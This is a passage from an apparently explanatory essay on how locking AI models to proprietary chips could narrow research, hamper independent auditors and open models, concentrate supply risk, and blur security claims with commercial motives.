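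Anyone could buy a GPU, so researchers could find a use for it that its makers hadn't planned. They are much less likely to do this with a chip that stays in one company's data centres. The company chooses which experiments to run on it, and will naturally prefer ideas that resemble the models it already sells. Chips made for today's models can also make alternatives look worse than they are. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which are designed to recognize how the parts of an object fit together. They ran slowly on both GPUs and TPUs because their operations didn't suit those chips.

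Research outside the big companies still depends mostly on Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers mention particular AI chips and projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, with Nvidia's chips remaining the default. If the leading models moved to proprietary chips that academics couldn't get, many academics would be testing ideas on hardware those models no longer used. A method that worked well on their GPUs might be slow on the proprietary chips, and companies might never try it.

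More kinds of chip could also make it more likely that an unusual idea finds hardware that suits it, but only if researchers have access to those chips and good software for them. Coding agents may help by writing the missing routines for ideas that chipmakers have ignored.

### Can outsiders check the model?

Outside researchers already can't run Claude or GPT on their own machines. They send requests to the developer's service or work under the developer's supervision, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Locking these models to certain chips would change little for most of these researchers.

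Dependence on proprietary chips would matter more for an auditor or government institute that a developer would trust with the weights. The auditor could run a GPU version on rented machines it chose. If the model worked only on the developer's chips, the auditor would have to use machines controlled by the developer or one of its corporate investors. The operator might see which tests the auditor ran and prepare the model for them next time. It could also refuse access after a critical report.

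Encryption with attestation avoids much of this problem when the chip is on general sale. The developer can add the auditor's machine to its list of approved hardware, and the auditor can then test the model without receiving a readable copy. If nobody outside the company can obtain the chip, the auditor has no machine for the developer to approve.

Open models would lose the most. Anyone can currently download one, examine its weights, and repeat another team's experiment. If a published model gave correct answers only on rented TPUs, people could do much less of this, and every test would depend on Google continuing to offer that generation of chip.

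Auditors sometimes need the developer's own hardware. The faults that made Claude choose wrong words in 2025 arose in software for TPUs, so someone testing the same weights on GPUs would have missed them. A thorough audit would test the model on the chips used to serve the public and then repeat some tests on independent machines, which would be impossible if the model could run only on the developer's proprietary chips.

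Relying on one chip would also make failures more serious, because a hidden flaw, a trade restriction or a dispute with the supplier could affect every copy of the model at once. Using several suppliers, as Anthropic does, gives less protection than it appears to, because chips with different designers can come from the same factory. For example, a long interruption at TSMC would affect both Nvidia and AMD.

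### Telling security from self-protection

A company that wants to keep its chips exclusive can say that wider access would help thieves. That may be true, but the restriction may also be profitable, just as Sia's sister company profited when Sia disabled rivals' mining machines. Outsiders can rarely determine a company's motives, but they can check whether the restriction provides the promised security.

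The company could start by publishing a threat model that states whom it is trying to stop and how. It could use RAND's five classes of attacker and explain how much protection its own chip adds beyond running encrypted weights on approved GPUs. If the chip adds very little, the case for exclusivity is mainly commercial. The company should also disclose where it keeps copies that aren't locked to its chip, because its claim that exclusive chips are essential would be hard to believe if it served the same model on ordinary GPUs in other clouds.

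Licensing is another test of whether the owner is withholding the chip for security. If the weights are encrypted, the owner can sell or rent the chip to rivals on published terms without losing security. With a fingerprint lock, the owner might have a good reason to refuse, because sales could weaken the lock. It could then let independent engineers confirm this and explain why it didn't choose a lock that allows sales.

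Finally, the company could give auditors access that it can't withdraw if it dislikes their findings. The auditors would need to test the lock and run the model on machines that the company doesn't operate, including at least one supplied by someone else. They should also be free to report that a cheaper or less exclusive method would have protected the weights equally well.
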